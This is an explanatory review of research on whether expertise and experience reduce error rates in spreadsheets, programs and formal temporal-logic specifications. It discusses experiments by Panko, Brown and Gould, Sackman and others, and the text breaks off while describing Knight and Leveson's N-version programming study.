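# Whether expertise and experience reduce error rates in spreadsheets, programs and formal specifications

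## Kinds of expertise and ways of counting errors

Spreadsheets, computer programs and formal specifications are models that people write in an exact notation, making errors at fairly steady rates. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, averaged 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants and found a cell error rate (the percentage of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error) of 3.9%. Four large collections of industrial code inspections gave between 1.9 and 3.7 errors per 100 lines of program. Giving the work to experts would largely solve the problem if they hardly ever made errors, but if they err about half as often as beginners, a large model will probably contain errors whoever writes it.

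The question matters most for formal specifications, which state what a system must or must not do in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. If the specification is subtly wrong, the bug survives the proof (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. As proofs become easier to produce, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects the difficulty to shift to defining the specification correctly. Plans to hold AI systems to formal specifications also depend on getting the specification right.

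*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, describes a case of this kind in an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. One routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. All the proofs succeeded, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the fault.

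### A requirement in English and in temporal logic

Many requirements concern the order of events, and temporal logics are formal languages for stating such requirements. Most of the research on errors in these languages concerns linear temporal logic (LTL). Signal temporal logic (STL), which is related, adds measured quantities and time limits. An LTL formula is true or false of a run of a system. A run is an endless sequence of moments, each with a list of the basic facts that hold at that moment. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

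| Operator | Name | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| `G x` | always | x holds then and at every later moment |
| `F x` | eventually | x holds then or at some later moment |
| `X x` | next | x holds at the following moment |
| `x U y` | until | y holds then or later, and x holds at every moment before that |

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, illustrate the logic with a lift: whenever someone presses the call button, the lift eventually arrives at that floor. In LTL this becomes

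`G(call → F arrive)`

where the arrow means "if … then". A plausible wrong version drops the first operator:

`call → F arrive`

The two formulas sound nearly alike when read aloud, but the second lacks "always" in front, so its condition applies only to the first moment of the run. If nobody presses the button at that moment, the second formula is true whatever happens afterwards, even if someone presses the button one moment later and waits for ever. A program that checked a lift controller against this formula would therefore accept a controller that never sends the lift.

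"Next" and "until" can express a stricter requirement, that a lamp lights at the moment after the press and stays lit until the lift arrives: `G(call → X(lamp U arrive))`. "Until" in LTL also requires that the lift does arrive, so the formula is violated if the lamp stays lit forever and the lift never comes. Half of one class of students missed this when Greenman and colleagues asked them to translate formulas into English.

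The missing "always" is also a real error, and in that study it was the most common one for both students and researchers translating English into LTL. It usually makes a formula too permissive. *Right or Wrong* (2024) analysed novices' answers to modelling exercises and found that the share of too-permissive formulas was about 15% for LTL and for logic with quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"), compared with about 7% for simpler logics. Such errors are hard to notice because a correct system satisfies both the wrong formula and the right one.

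A finished proof does not reveal errors in the specification either. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a dataset of formalised programming tasks, human reviewers confirmed errors in 21 of the 300 test problems, and work on a correctness proof exposed one more. Nine of the faulty specifications already had a theorem proved against them. Having AI write the specifications has not solved the problem. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), AI agents resolved many more programming issues when they received a correct specification, but gained nothing from writing their own, which missed part of the required behaviour.

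### What makes someone an expert

Someone who writes a spreadsheet, program or formal specification can count as an expert on several grounds. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject being modelled, such as lifts, company accounts or reactor safety. Notation experience is practice with the language or tool used to write the model. Job experience is the number of years worked, as listed on a curriculum vitae. Measured skill is how well a person does on a test of the task itself.

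People can be experts in a field without having a secure command of the notation they use in it. The study by Greenman and colleagues began with a research talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, opened with a short introduction to the logic that contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

It is often hard to tell from an error which kind of knowledge failed. Irons (2008), in *The Wall and The Ball*, analyses a forecasting spreadsheet from Benninga's 1997 finance textbook. The sheet computes tax as a fixed share of profit and dividends as a fixed share of what is left, without checking that there is a profit. When the firm makes a loss in the second forecast year, the sheet still computes a tax and a dividend, both with the signs reversed. A single "if" condition would have prevented this, but the error was still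 there in the second edition. Irons leaves open whether whoever wrote the formulas did not know the accounting rule, forgot that income can be negative, or took a shortcut that was good enough for a demonstration.

Gerald Weinberg's 1971 book on the psychology of programming gives one reason why the two kinds of knowledge grow at different speeds, and *Spreadsheet Engineering* (Grossman, 2002) applies it to spreadsheets. An amateur who writes a program is learning about the problem and gets around any difficulty with the language as fast as possible, whereas a professional stops to find out why the difficulty arose. On this account, an accountant who has used spreadsheets for ten years may have learned a lot about accounting but rather little about programming.

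Years of experience are a weak guide to skill even among programmers. Peitek, Mucke and colleagues (2023), in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, asked 37 programmers to read up to 32 short Java programs and give the output of each. Their scores, measured in correct answers per minute, had a correlation of only 0.15 with years of programming (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and 0.59 with their ratings of themselves against their peers. The scores combine speed and accuracy, and 27 of the 37 were students, so the experiment does not settle whether experience lowers the error rate, but it does count against using years as a measure of skill. Self-ratings may not be a safe substitute, since Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, found in a survey of 335 developers that such ratings depend on context.

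Professionals can also lack experience with a particular method or task. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, cites an experiment in which professionals wrote no better code than students because they had to write tests before the code, a method that was new to them. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) reports that, of 63 studies that took programmers' experience into account, only ten looked at experience with the specific task, and none measured experience by performance on the task.

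Studies use the word "experienced" for very different people. In one spreadsheet experiment that *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reviews, it meant at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development. In Swain and Guttman's 1983 tables for estimating human error, it meant more than six months on the task. Greenman and colleagues surveyed researchers who all had some prior exposure to linear temporal logic (LTL), but that could be a little or a great deal. Experience might therefore reduce errors in one of these groups even if it shows no benefit in another.

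### Rates, ratios and floors

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, so it depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity. Irons asked eleven volunteers to each build a spreadsheet to estimate the cost of a garden wall. The cell error rate was 1.67% when counted in the usual way, but including text cells and poor readability raised it to 6.9% for the same spreadsheets. Two of the eleven (18%) contained computational errors. Other researchers have counted only formula cells, only cells that link one sheet to another, or errors that the author had not yet had a chance to correct, so their rates are not directly comparable.

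The error ratio is the novices' error rate divided by the experienced group's rate on the same task. Panko illustrates it with figures from Swain and Guttman's tables. On a task that calls for judgement, an experienced worker errs in 1.2% of actions, and the estimate for a novice is 2.4%. The ratio is 2, so experience halves the errors, but the absolute gap is 1.2 percentage points and the share of correct actions rises only from 97.6% to 98.8%. When Greenman and colleagues tested translation from English into LTL, they marked 47% of students' answers wrong and 28% of researchers'. That ratio is smaller, about 1.7, but the gap is 19 points. Experience therefore seems to help more in the first case when judged by the ratio alone, and more in the second when judged by the gap alone. The error rate that remains matters most to someone who has to rely on the finished model.

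The error floor is the error rate that remains however much experience is added. Panko argues that there is one, and Swain and Guttman's tables stop adjusting for practice after about six months. Because no one can observe unlimited experience, a floor can only be extrapolated from a curve that has flattened. The floor also depends on working conditions. The same tables multiply an experienced worker's error rate by five when a task needs judgement and stress is moderately high. The remaining errors may be slips (a right plan carried out wrongly), lapses (a forgotten step) or mistakes (a wrong plan carried out as intended).

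All these rates measure how often people make errors. Detection rates instead measure the share of existing errors that people find. People who get 95% to 99% of their cells or statements right do much worse at finding errors. Panko reports that spreadsheet inspectors found 60% of the errors on average in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, and that single inspectors of program code found only 20% to 40%. Someone can be good at one task and ordinary at the other, so evidence about how often experts make errors does not show how well they find them.

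### Fifty chances to be wrong

Small rates add up over a whole model. Suppose a specification has 50 elements, each with the same chance *e* of containing an error, and suppose the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one element makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 50 are right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself 50 times, and the chance of at least one error is

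1 − (1 − *e*)⁵⁰

At 4%, the chance that everything is right is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one error.

| Error rate per element | Expected errors in 50 elements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 | 87% |
| 2% | 1 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |

An expert who makes errors half as often as the novice in the first row reduces the expected number of errors from two to one, but the specification is still more likely than not to contain an error. Lowering that chance to 5% would require an expert who makes errors one-fortieth as often as the novice, a rate of 0.1%. That rate is low enough only for a small specification, since with 500 elements it gives a 39% chance of at least one error. In the small specification, an inspector who caught 60% of the novice's errors would reduce the effective error rate from 4% to 1.6% and the chance of a remaining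 error to about 55%, slightly better than the uninspected work of the expert who makes half as many errors.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster. An author who believes that "until" does not require the lift to arrive may repeat the error in every formula that uses the operator. In the garden wall task, nine of eleven spreadsheets had no computational errors, and the other two had several each. Clustering concentrates errors in fewer models, so for a given average error rate the calculation overstates the chance that a model contains an error. The overstatement can be small. *Spreadsheet Errors* gives cell error rates of at least 1% to 2% for laboratory spreadsheets, most of them with 25 to 50 cells. For those rates and sizes, the calculation predicts that 22% to 64% of the spreadsheets should contain an error, and 51% did.

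### What different studies can show

In an experiment on building, everyone gets the same task and the researcher knows the right answer, so the researcher can count every error and compare groups directly. However, the tasks are artificial. Feitelson sorts studies by whether the participants are students or professionals and whether the problem is a toy or a real one, and warns that toy problems cannot draw out the deep knowledge experts bring to complex situations. The LTL survey had this limitation too, because its questions were abstract and did not come from a project. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to ten years of experience, so an experienced group may differ from the novices in talent or training as well.

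Experiments on finding errors usually use a document with planted errors. Researchers then know how many there are to find, but the planted errors may not resemble those that people make on their own. Records of real projects cover larger tasks than laboratory experiments do, done under real deadlines. However, they include only the errors that somebody found, and if managers give the hardest parts to their best people, experience will look less useful than it is. A case report can show that specialists make a particular error, but it can't give an error rate without a count of the opportunities to make it. Theories of skill give reasons why the benefit of practice should level off and predict where this should happen, and the other kinds of study can test these predictions.

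## Experiments on building spreadsheets

In a typical experiment, participants build a spreadsheet from a short written problem, and the researcher checks it against a model solution. Few of these experiments included people with much experience, and even fewer compared them with novices on the same task. The experiments show that experienced people still make errors often. They provide much less evidence of how far experience helps, so they do not establish the popular claim that it makes no difference.

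### Experienced people at work

In the best-known experiment with experienced developers, in 1987, Brown and Gould asked nine IBM employees to build three spreadsheets each from word problems. Kruck and Sheetz report in *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory* that the employees had one to five years of experience. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 12 (44%) contained errors. Counting omissions as errors raises the total to 17 (63%), according to Panko's 2016 review.

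All nine developers made at least one error, but this adds little to the finding that 63% of the spreadsheets were wrong. If each spreadsheet independently had a 63% chance of being wrong, a developer would get all three right only 5% of the time, and the chance that all nine developers would make at least one error would also be about 63%.

Most of the errors in Brown and Gould's experiment were in formulas. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports 15 errors that produced wrong numbers, of which 11 involved formulas, three were typing mistakes and one was a rounding error. The developers found the problems simpler than their usual work and spent little time planning. They were still "quite confident" on average that their spreadsheets were right, or four on a scale of five, according to *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*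 (Panko, 2003). The experiment disproves the idea that experienced people hardly ever make errors, but it had no novice group, so it can't show how their error rate compares with that of novices.

*Errors in Spreadsheet Use* (Floyd and Pyun, 1987), a study from New York University, has the same gap. Floyd and Pyun videotaped 14 experienced users of Lotus 1-2-3 and Multiplan, two early spreadsheet programs. All 14 were full-time MBA students at the University of Michigan, and many had used spreadsheets at work. They entered two small spreadsheets from a printed sheet that showed the finished result, and then modified them. They made 488 errors, about 35 each. Floyd and Pyun counted errors as they happened on the tape, so the total does not show how many were left at the end. It includes 157 typing errors and 119 formatting errors, such as wrong indentation, but only 41 cases of a wrong formula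 or command.

Some of these errors stemmed more from the software than from the user. Multiplan users had to switch to a text mode before typing a label, and they forgot to do so 26 times. They made this error despite their practice with the program, but the experiment included no novices, so it is impossible to tell whether beginners would have made it more often.

Counting errors before people can correct them also explains why some experienced groups look worse than students. *Spreadsheet Errors* lists error rates of 9.3% for 21 experienced users in a 1988 study by Lerch and 21% for 14 experienced developers in a study by Olson and Nilsen, both higher than most of the student rates in the same table. Both studies counted errors before they could be corrected, and looked only at formula cells. Powell and colleagues add that 12 of the 56 formulas in this research, also 21%, took at least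 one keystroke more than necessary. An extra keystroke does not necessarily leave an error in the spreadsheet.

### The wall task

The most direct comparison of more and less experienced people uses a problem that Panko designed to need almost no specialist knowledge (*Hitting the Wall*, 1996). The participant prepares a bid to build a wall in either lava rock or brick. The problem gives the dimensions, the price of each material, the hourly wage, an extra 20% for fringe benefits and a profit margin of 30%. A crew of two will work three eight-hour days. The model solution has 25 cells.

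Panko first gave the task to 72 undergraduates majoring in information systems. They made only 30 errors, a cell error rate of 1.7%, but 27 of the 72 models (38%) were wrong. Students who made errors rated their own spreadsheet expertise no lower than those who made none. This is a weak test because the ratings varied little, with 65% of the students putting themselves in the top three points of a seven-point scale. Panko asked 36 questions in all, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on only three, when chance alone would produce about two.

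In 1998 Panko and Sprague gave the wall task to 102 undergraduates and 50 MBA students. Of the 152 models, 35% were wrong. *Spreadsheet Errors* breaks down the results for the undergraduates and 43 of the MBA students. It counts at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development as considerable experience.

| Group | People | Models with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
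| MBA students with little or no experience | 26 | 35% | 2.1% |
| MBA students with 250 hours or more | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |

Panko and Sprague found no statistically significant difference between the groups, although the most experienced group in the table made errors half as often as the others. Even that group consisted of students with 250 hours of practice, who were not experts in the usual sense. Findings like this one have still led to broader claims. For example, a 2008 article on spreadsheet errors in a Society of Actuaries newsletter said that rates "were similar for novices and experts".

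### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

By convention, a difference between groups is statistically significant if a gap that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the groups are really equal. When a result is not significant, the groups may be equal, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference, even a large one.

The experienced group produced four wrong models out of 17. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true error rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from roughly 10% to 47%. The undergraduates' true rate probably lies between 27% and 45%. Half of their observed rate would be about 18%, well inside the experienced group's range, so the result is consistent with experience halving the error rate. It is also consistent with experience slightly raising it. But it is evidence against a rate close to zero for the experienced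 group, since even the bottom of the range means one wrong model in ten on a very easy task.

The experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit from experience. If experience halved the share of wrong models from 35% to 17.5%, a comparison of 17 experienced people with 102 novices would reach significance only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would take about 100 people in each group. Panko's *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* recommends a general minimum of 30 to 50 people per group, and the experienced group had only 17.

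The cell error rates look more precise than they are. If the model solution again had 25 cells, the experienced students built about 425 cells, and their 1.1% error rate means they made about five errors. At the undergraduates' rate, they would have made about nine. One error more or fewer would have changed the experienced group's rate by almost a quarter of a percentage point.

The best estimate from the experiment is therefore an error ratio of 2, though it is very uncertain. Panko (2016) reports that the same ratio is common in research on human error, citing Swain and Guttman's tables and five other studies published between 1975 and 1993. If the ratio is right, experience helps but does not make a large model safe, as in the earlier example with 50 elements.

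Kruck and Sheetz offer another reason why the groups had similar error rates. The undergraduates in their comparison had received instructions for testing and debugging their spreadsheets, and 37% of their models were wrong, compared with 30% for all the MBA students. Kruck and Sheetz presume that the debugging made up for the undergraduates' lack of experience. If so, the experiment compared experience with instruction in checking, and is weaker evidence of how much experience helps when nobody checks.

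### Does knowing accounting help?

The wall task was designed to leave out domain expertise, which could matter more in an earlier task. In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) asked third- and fourth-year business students to build a pro forma income statement, which forecasts a company's revenue, costs and profit. The model solution had 42 cells, half of them formulas. Students worked alone, in pairs or in fours, and this part of the experiment excluded accounting and finance majors. Panko and Halverson then gave the task to 49 MBA students, 16 of whom had more than 250 hours of experience, averaging 630 hours.

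| Group | Models with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Business students alone (42 people) | 79% | 5.6% |
| Pairs (23 pairs) | 78% | 3.8% |
| Teams of four (11 teams) | 64% | 1.9% |
| Accounting and finance students alone | 65% | 3.1% |
| All MBA students (49 people) | 57% | 1.0% |
| MBA students with over 250 hours (16 people) | 56% | 0.9% |

For accounting and finance, the share of wrong models comes from Kruck and Sheetz, and the cell error rate comes from Panko's 1996 paper on the wall task. That paper reports rates of 5.5% for business students working alone and 2.0% for teams of four, apparently from a slightly different count of the same experiment.

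The published error rate of 5.6% for undergraduates is about six times the 0.9% for MBA students, but both published MBA rates are too low unless Panko and Halverson used more than 42 cells per student for this group. If 9 of the 16 experienced MBA students produced wrong models, they made at least nine errors in 16 × 42 = 672 cells, a rate of at least 1.3%. Likewise, 28 wrong models from all 49 MBA students require a rate of at least 1.4%. With the corrected minimum of 1.3%, the undergraduates' error rate is at most about four times that of the experienced MBA students.

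Hours of spreadsheet practice do not seem to explain why the experienced MBA students made fewer errors than the undergraduates. The published percentages imply that about 58% of the less experienced MBA students built a wrong model, compared with 56% of the experienced ones. Kruck and Sheetz report that the experienced MBA students did significantly better than the undergraduates, but not significantly better than the other MBA students. With only 16 people in the experienced group, this comparison could also miss a moderate benefit from experience. Still, the clearest gap is between undergraduates and MBA students, who may differ in business knowledge, age, work experience and general ability as well as in spreadsheet practice.

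The accounting and finance students are a better guide to the effect of domain expertise, because they were also undergraduates but knew more about the subject of the task. Their error rate was 3.1%, compared with 5.5% for other business students, an error ratio of about 1.8. An accounting student would already know how the parts of an income statement fit together. Panko thought that a lack of accounting knowledge almost certainly contributed to the other students' high rate of one type of logic error.

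The gap may have causes other than domain expertise. Students who choose to major in accounting may already be more careful with figures or have used spreadsheets more. To separate these explanations, researchers could give both groups a second task unrelated to accounting. If the gap disappeared, that would point to domain expertise, and if it remained, that would point to carefulness or practice with spreadsheets.

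For a later experiment, reported in 2003, Panko turned the income statement into a forecast for a maker of microwave slow cookers, clarified the wording, and removed a subtask about a capital purchase that most students had been unable to do. He again excluded accounting and finance students. The 35 students who worked alone had a cell error rate of 4.6%, somewhat below the earlier 5.6%, but 86% of their models were wrong. The comparison is rough because the participants and the wording both changed, but it suggests that missing accounting knowledge caused a limited part of the errors.

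### A second pair of eyes, or a third

Teamwork reduced the cell error rate more than accounting knowledge did. The rate was 2.0% for teams of four and 5.5% for students working alone. That is a ratio of about 2.8, compared with 1.8 for the accounting and finance students. The share of models that were wrong was nearly the same for teams of four (64%) as for the accounting and finance students (65%), but the figure for teams is very uncertain because there were only 11 of them. Pairs did slightly better than individuals, but the difference was not significant.

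The slow cooker experiment gives stronger evidence because Panko randomly assigned students to work alone or in threes, and researchers cannot randomly assign majors or levels of experience. Four of the 15 teams (27%) produced a wrong model, compared with 86% of individuals, and *Spreadsheet Errors* gives the teams' cell error rate as 1.0%. Panko and Halverson (2001) report in *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* that teamwork reduced errors by 78%. The difference in the share of wrong models was large enough to detect even with so few teams, since the 95% intervals, about 11% to 52% for teams and 71% to 94% for individuals, do not overlap.

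A team that takes as long as one person also uses three or four times as much labour for the same spreadsheet. Teams also missed errors they could have caught, falling short of a statistical benchmark in the 2001 paper based on pooling the work of people who had built their spreadsheets separately. Teams whose work went most smoothly, and whose members were happiest with it, were more likely than the others to make errors.

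Teams remove errors of logic more readily when one member can easily convince the rest. Panko and Halverson divide these errors into "Eureka" errors, which are easy to prove once somebody points them out, and "Cassandra" errors, which are hard to demonstrate. Teams were very good at avoiding omissions and did well on Eureka errors, but not on Cassandra errors. They often missed slips in typing or pointing because these happened too fast, while the other members were looking away from the screen.

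Teamwork and domain expertise may therefore reduce different kinds of errors. Four people who do not know how to account for a purchase can agree on the wrong treatment, and even if one of them has doubts, the others may be unable to judge who is right. An accountant might avoid that error but still forget a cost that a second reader would notice. None of these experiments compared teams that included an accountant with teams that did not.

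Specific advice on building spreadsheets can also help people with little experience. In an experiment by Kruck that Powell and colleagues review, students who received guidance on planning, on keeping formulas simple or on testing made between 4.2 and 4.6 errors on average, compared with 6.4 in a control group. The control group therefore made about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many errors, a ratio not far below the apparent effect of studying accounting. Part of what distinguishes experienced developers may be that they know advice of this kind, which takes far less than 250 hours to teach.

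### Students, small tasks and remembered hours

The wall task may hide part of the benefit of experience. In Panko's first experiment, 11 of the 30 errors came from overlooking that each crew had two people. Panko's 2016 review reports that Panko and Sprague's participants made similar mistakes: 53% of their errors were omissions, nearly all of the number of workers, days or hours. About half of their errors therefore came from failing to keep in mind a few numbers from two sentences, and it is not obvious why accounting knowledge or spreadsheet practice should help much with that. In *Improving Methodology*, Panko calls the task especially problematic because people make so few errors on it, and asks for longer and more varied tasks.

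Feitelson's warning about toy problems applies here too. Powell and colleagues note that real spreadsheets are typically large, and that teams develop them over a long period and use them repeatedly. An experienced developer may avoid most errors by choosing a layout that still makes sense after a year of changes, and a 25-cell problem that nobody will use again cannot measure this. Brown and Gould suspected that their 44% understated the true rate because problems at work are often poorly defined, while theirs came with complete instructions. Small tasks can understate both the errors that experienced people make and their advantage over novices.

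Using students narrows the range of experience. On the income statement, the MBA students in the more experienced group had at least 250 hours of experience, or about six weeks of full-time work, and an average of 630 hours, or about 16 weeks. Many professionals have built spreadsheets for years, and a comparison among students cannot show whether those additional years help. Brown and Gould's developers had more experience than the students, but their 63% error rate cannot be compared with the students' rates because the problems were different.

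Hours of experience are also a crude measure. The students estimated their own hours, and few people can do this accurately. Mistaken estimates put some students in the wrong group, and the sharp cut-off separates someone with 240 hours from someone with 260. If the mistakes are random, they make the groups more alike and a real benefit harder to see. The hours may also have taught the students little about avoiding errors, as Grossman's account of amateur programmers would suggest. Differences in talent, however, make experience look more helpful than it is, since people who are good with spreadsheets probably choose to use them more.

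## Experiments on writing programs

Most people in the spreadsheet experiments were students with at most a few hundred hours of practice. Programming experiments also include professionals with many years of work experience, and one analysis covers 1,356 developers. The results suggest that programmers improve greatly during their first years of learning, but there is little evidence that further years in a job reduce errors.

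### The 28-to-1 programmer

Many people in software believe that the best programmers are ten or more times as good as the worst. The usual evidence is an experiment that Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968). The experiment compared how fast programmers debug when they work at a terminal and when they hand in each run and wait two hours for the result. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the only path through a maze. The differences between programmers were more striking than the difference between working methods. On the algebra program, the slowest programmer needed 170 hours of debugging and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

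This is a ratio of times, not of errors. Debugging ended only when the program handled a standard set of test inputs correctly, so the slowest and fastest programmers' finished programs had passed the same tests.

Prechelt (1999) explains in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* that the figure is also wrong as a measure of time. It mixes people who worked at the terminal with people who had to wait for their results, and within either group the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the twelve wrote in assembly language, which spells out the machine's individual instructions, instead of the recommended high-level language, and two of them took longer than anyone else. Without the assembly programmers, the largest ratio falls to 9.5 to 1. Dickey had pointed out these mistakes in 1981, but people kept quoting the number.

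Comparing the slowest person with the fastest has another weakness, because the ratio tends to grow with the size of the group. Prechelt instead compared the median times of the slower and faster halves of each group. In data from 61 tasks and 614 participants, the slower half typically took about twice as long, although the gap was often larger when people wrote whole programs. In a 1984 study by DeMarco and Lister, 166 professional developers solved the same task, and the ratio between the halves was 1.9.

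Talent, the choice of language and luck on the day can all make programmers' results vary widely, so wide variation does not show that experience has an effect. All twelve programmers in the original experiment were experienced, and they still differed enormously. Nine trainees in a companion experiment also differed widely. To find the effect of experience, researchers have to check whether more experienced people do better on average. The correlation of 0.15 that Peitek and colleagues found means that years of programming accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores (0.15 squared).

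### Students and professionals

Feitelson lists about three dozen studies that compare people with different amounts of training or experience. Participants read, tested or reviewed programs and diagrams in most of these studies, and wrote code in only a few. Professionals were usually faster or more effective than students, but the size of their advantage depended heavily on the task.

The difference between experts and novices was moderate on very simple tasks. In a 1985 experiment by Wiedenbeck, ten experts with over 10,000 hours of programming made 40% fewer errors than ten novices with a few hundred hours. Both groups had to recognise incorrect lines and say what short pieces of standard code did, which is closer to reading code than to writing it. The novices made about 1.7 times as many errors as the experts, much the same ratio as between accounting students and other business students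 building an income statement.

Soloway and Ehrlich argued in 1984 that experienced programmers do better because they know standard solutions and follow unwritten conventions. They tested 94 novices and 45 advanced students on programs that followed or broke these conventions. The advanced students did better on the conventional programs but fell almost to the novices' level on the others, which suggests that this kind of experience helps least with unusual problems.

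Experts may also consider more of the cases that a program has to handle. Jeffries and colleagues asked five undergraduates and four experts to design a program that compiles a book's index. Both groups broke the problem into parts in the same way, but the undergraduates tended to settle for the first solution they found, and they missed or ignored subtle end cases. Nine people are too few to estimate an error ratio, but the omissions resemble those in Panko's wall task, where students forgot that each crew had two workers.

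The way a program is organised can determine whether experience helps. Arisholm and Sjøberg had 158 students and consultants change the software of a simple coffee machine. In one version, a central component controlled everything. In the other, the central component delegated work to other components, a design that experts in object-oriented programming consider better. Undergraduates and junior consultants had trouble with the delegated version, whereas graduate students and senior consultants did better with it. A comparison using only one design would have given a misleading picture of the value of experience.

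The experiment on test-driven development mentioned earlier was by Salman and colleagues (2015), who compared 17 graduate students with 24 professionals. Both groups were new to this method, in which programmers write tests before code. Feitelson reports that the two groups' code was of similar quality when they used it, but had differed when they used traditional methods they already knew.

The experiment was too small to show that the groups were equal. It had an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference only if the true difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. (The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically are from their group's average.) Also, graduate students are not beginners. Still, the contrast between the two methods suggests that practice with a particular method matters more than being a professional.

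### Years at work and years of study

*Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality* (Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference between general and specific experience more clearly. It uses data from 115 programmers in ten experiments at four companies and three universities. The participants' average experience ranged from none to ten years. The programmers worked in small steps and tested each step after writing it, which is closer to ordinary practice than test-driven development is. Dieste and colleagues measured how well the programs worked and how productive the programmers were.

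Programming experience in industry had no apparent effect on either measure, but experience in academia tended to improve both. Familiarity with the testing framework and the development environment (the program in which people write and run their code) also helped. Dieste and colleagues suggest that university study works like deliberate practice, in which people try to improve, and that routine work does not.

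The results may have other explanations. People with more academic experience may have been more able, and the tasks may have resembled university exercises more than professional work. A sample of 115 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26, so a sample that size would probably be too small to detect one as weak as the 0.15 in the experiment by Peitek and colleagues. The result is good evidence against a strong effect of years in industry, but it does not rule out a weak one.

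In 1979, Sheppard and colleagues found that professional programmers' years of experience did not correlate with how well they understood or modified programs. Similarly, Lopes, Oliveira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Aged to Perfection?*, found no significant relation between experience and the density of quality problems in the public code of 98 freelance developers.

### Ten exercises and 1,356 developers

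The largest comparison uses records from a training course. Between 1995 and 2006, instructors from the Software Engineering Institute taught developers around the world to keep detailed records of their own work. Everyone wrote the same ten programs, each typically 100 to 200 lines long. Most of the exercises were statistical, but the instructions supplied the formulas, algorithms and test cases, so participants did not need domain expertise. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1,356 developers who used one of five common languages.

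The developers recorded a defect whenever they had to correct a mistake after finishing the stage of work in which they made it, such as a coding mistake exposed by a test. They reported introducing about 92,000 defects in design and coding, counted before correction. This was nearly seven per program, or roughly 3 to 7 per 100 lines. They removed about 32,000 defects during testing, more than two per program.

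Shrikanth and colleagues called developers experts if they had at least three years of experience, which they treated as equivalent to 5,000 hours, and novices if they had less. After rescaling, the median number of coding defects per exercise was 6 for experts and 5 for novices, which was not a meaningful difference by their statistical test. Experts did not have a lower median in any of the five languages.

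| Language | Median for novices | Median for experts |
|---|---|---|
| C# | 3 | 5 |
| Visual Basic | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| Java | 6 | 6 |
| C++ | 6 | 7 |

In C#, Visual Basic and C, the test even ranked novices ahead of experts. Shrikanth and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Experienced developers may notice and record more of their own mistakes, which would make them look worse than they are and could hide a real benefit of experience.

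The sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit, unlike in the wall task, which had only 17 experienced students. The definition of a novice matters more, because almost all the classes took place in industry. The novices were therefore mostly working developers with up to three years of experience, and many were probably past the stage when they improved fastest. The comparison shows little benefit from experience beyond three years, but it does not show that a complete beginner would have done as well.

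The count also includes many errors that would never have reached a user. Developers checked their code before compiling it, the step that translates a program for the machine and exposes many typing errors. The instructors asked them to switch off automatic checks in their editors so that there would be more defects to find. This measure therefore would not show whether experts make as many slips as novices but leave fewer serious errors in the finished program.

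The records also give reason to doubt that faster programmers make fewer errors, even if some programmers are several times faster than others. Shrikanth and colleagues found that the number of lines a developer wrote per hour typically had about zero correlation with the number of coding defects. An earlier analysis of the same data by Nichols found that developers who were productive on one exercise were not necessarily productive on another.

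Defects varied more with the programming language than with years of experience. The rescaled median for design and coding defects combined was 5 in C# and Visual Basic and 11 in C++. The developers chose their own languages, so this gap could reflect differences between the people who used each language. The gap does show that the measure could detect large enough differences between groups.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

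In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently, and the system takes the majority answer. This might protect against experts' errors, as long as the experts make different ones. The method was long too expensive for most uses, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

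In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after problems in an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on another million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

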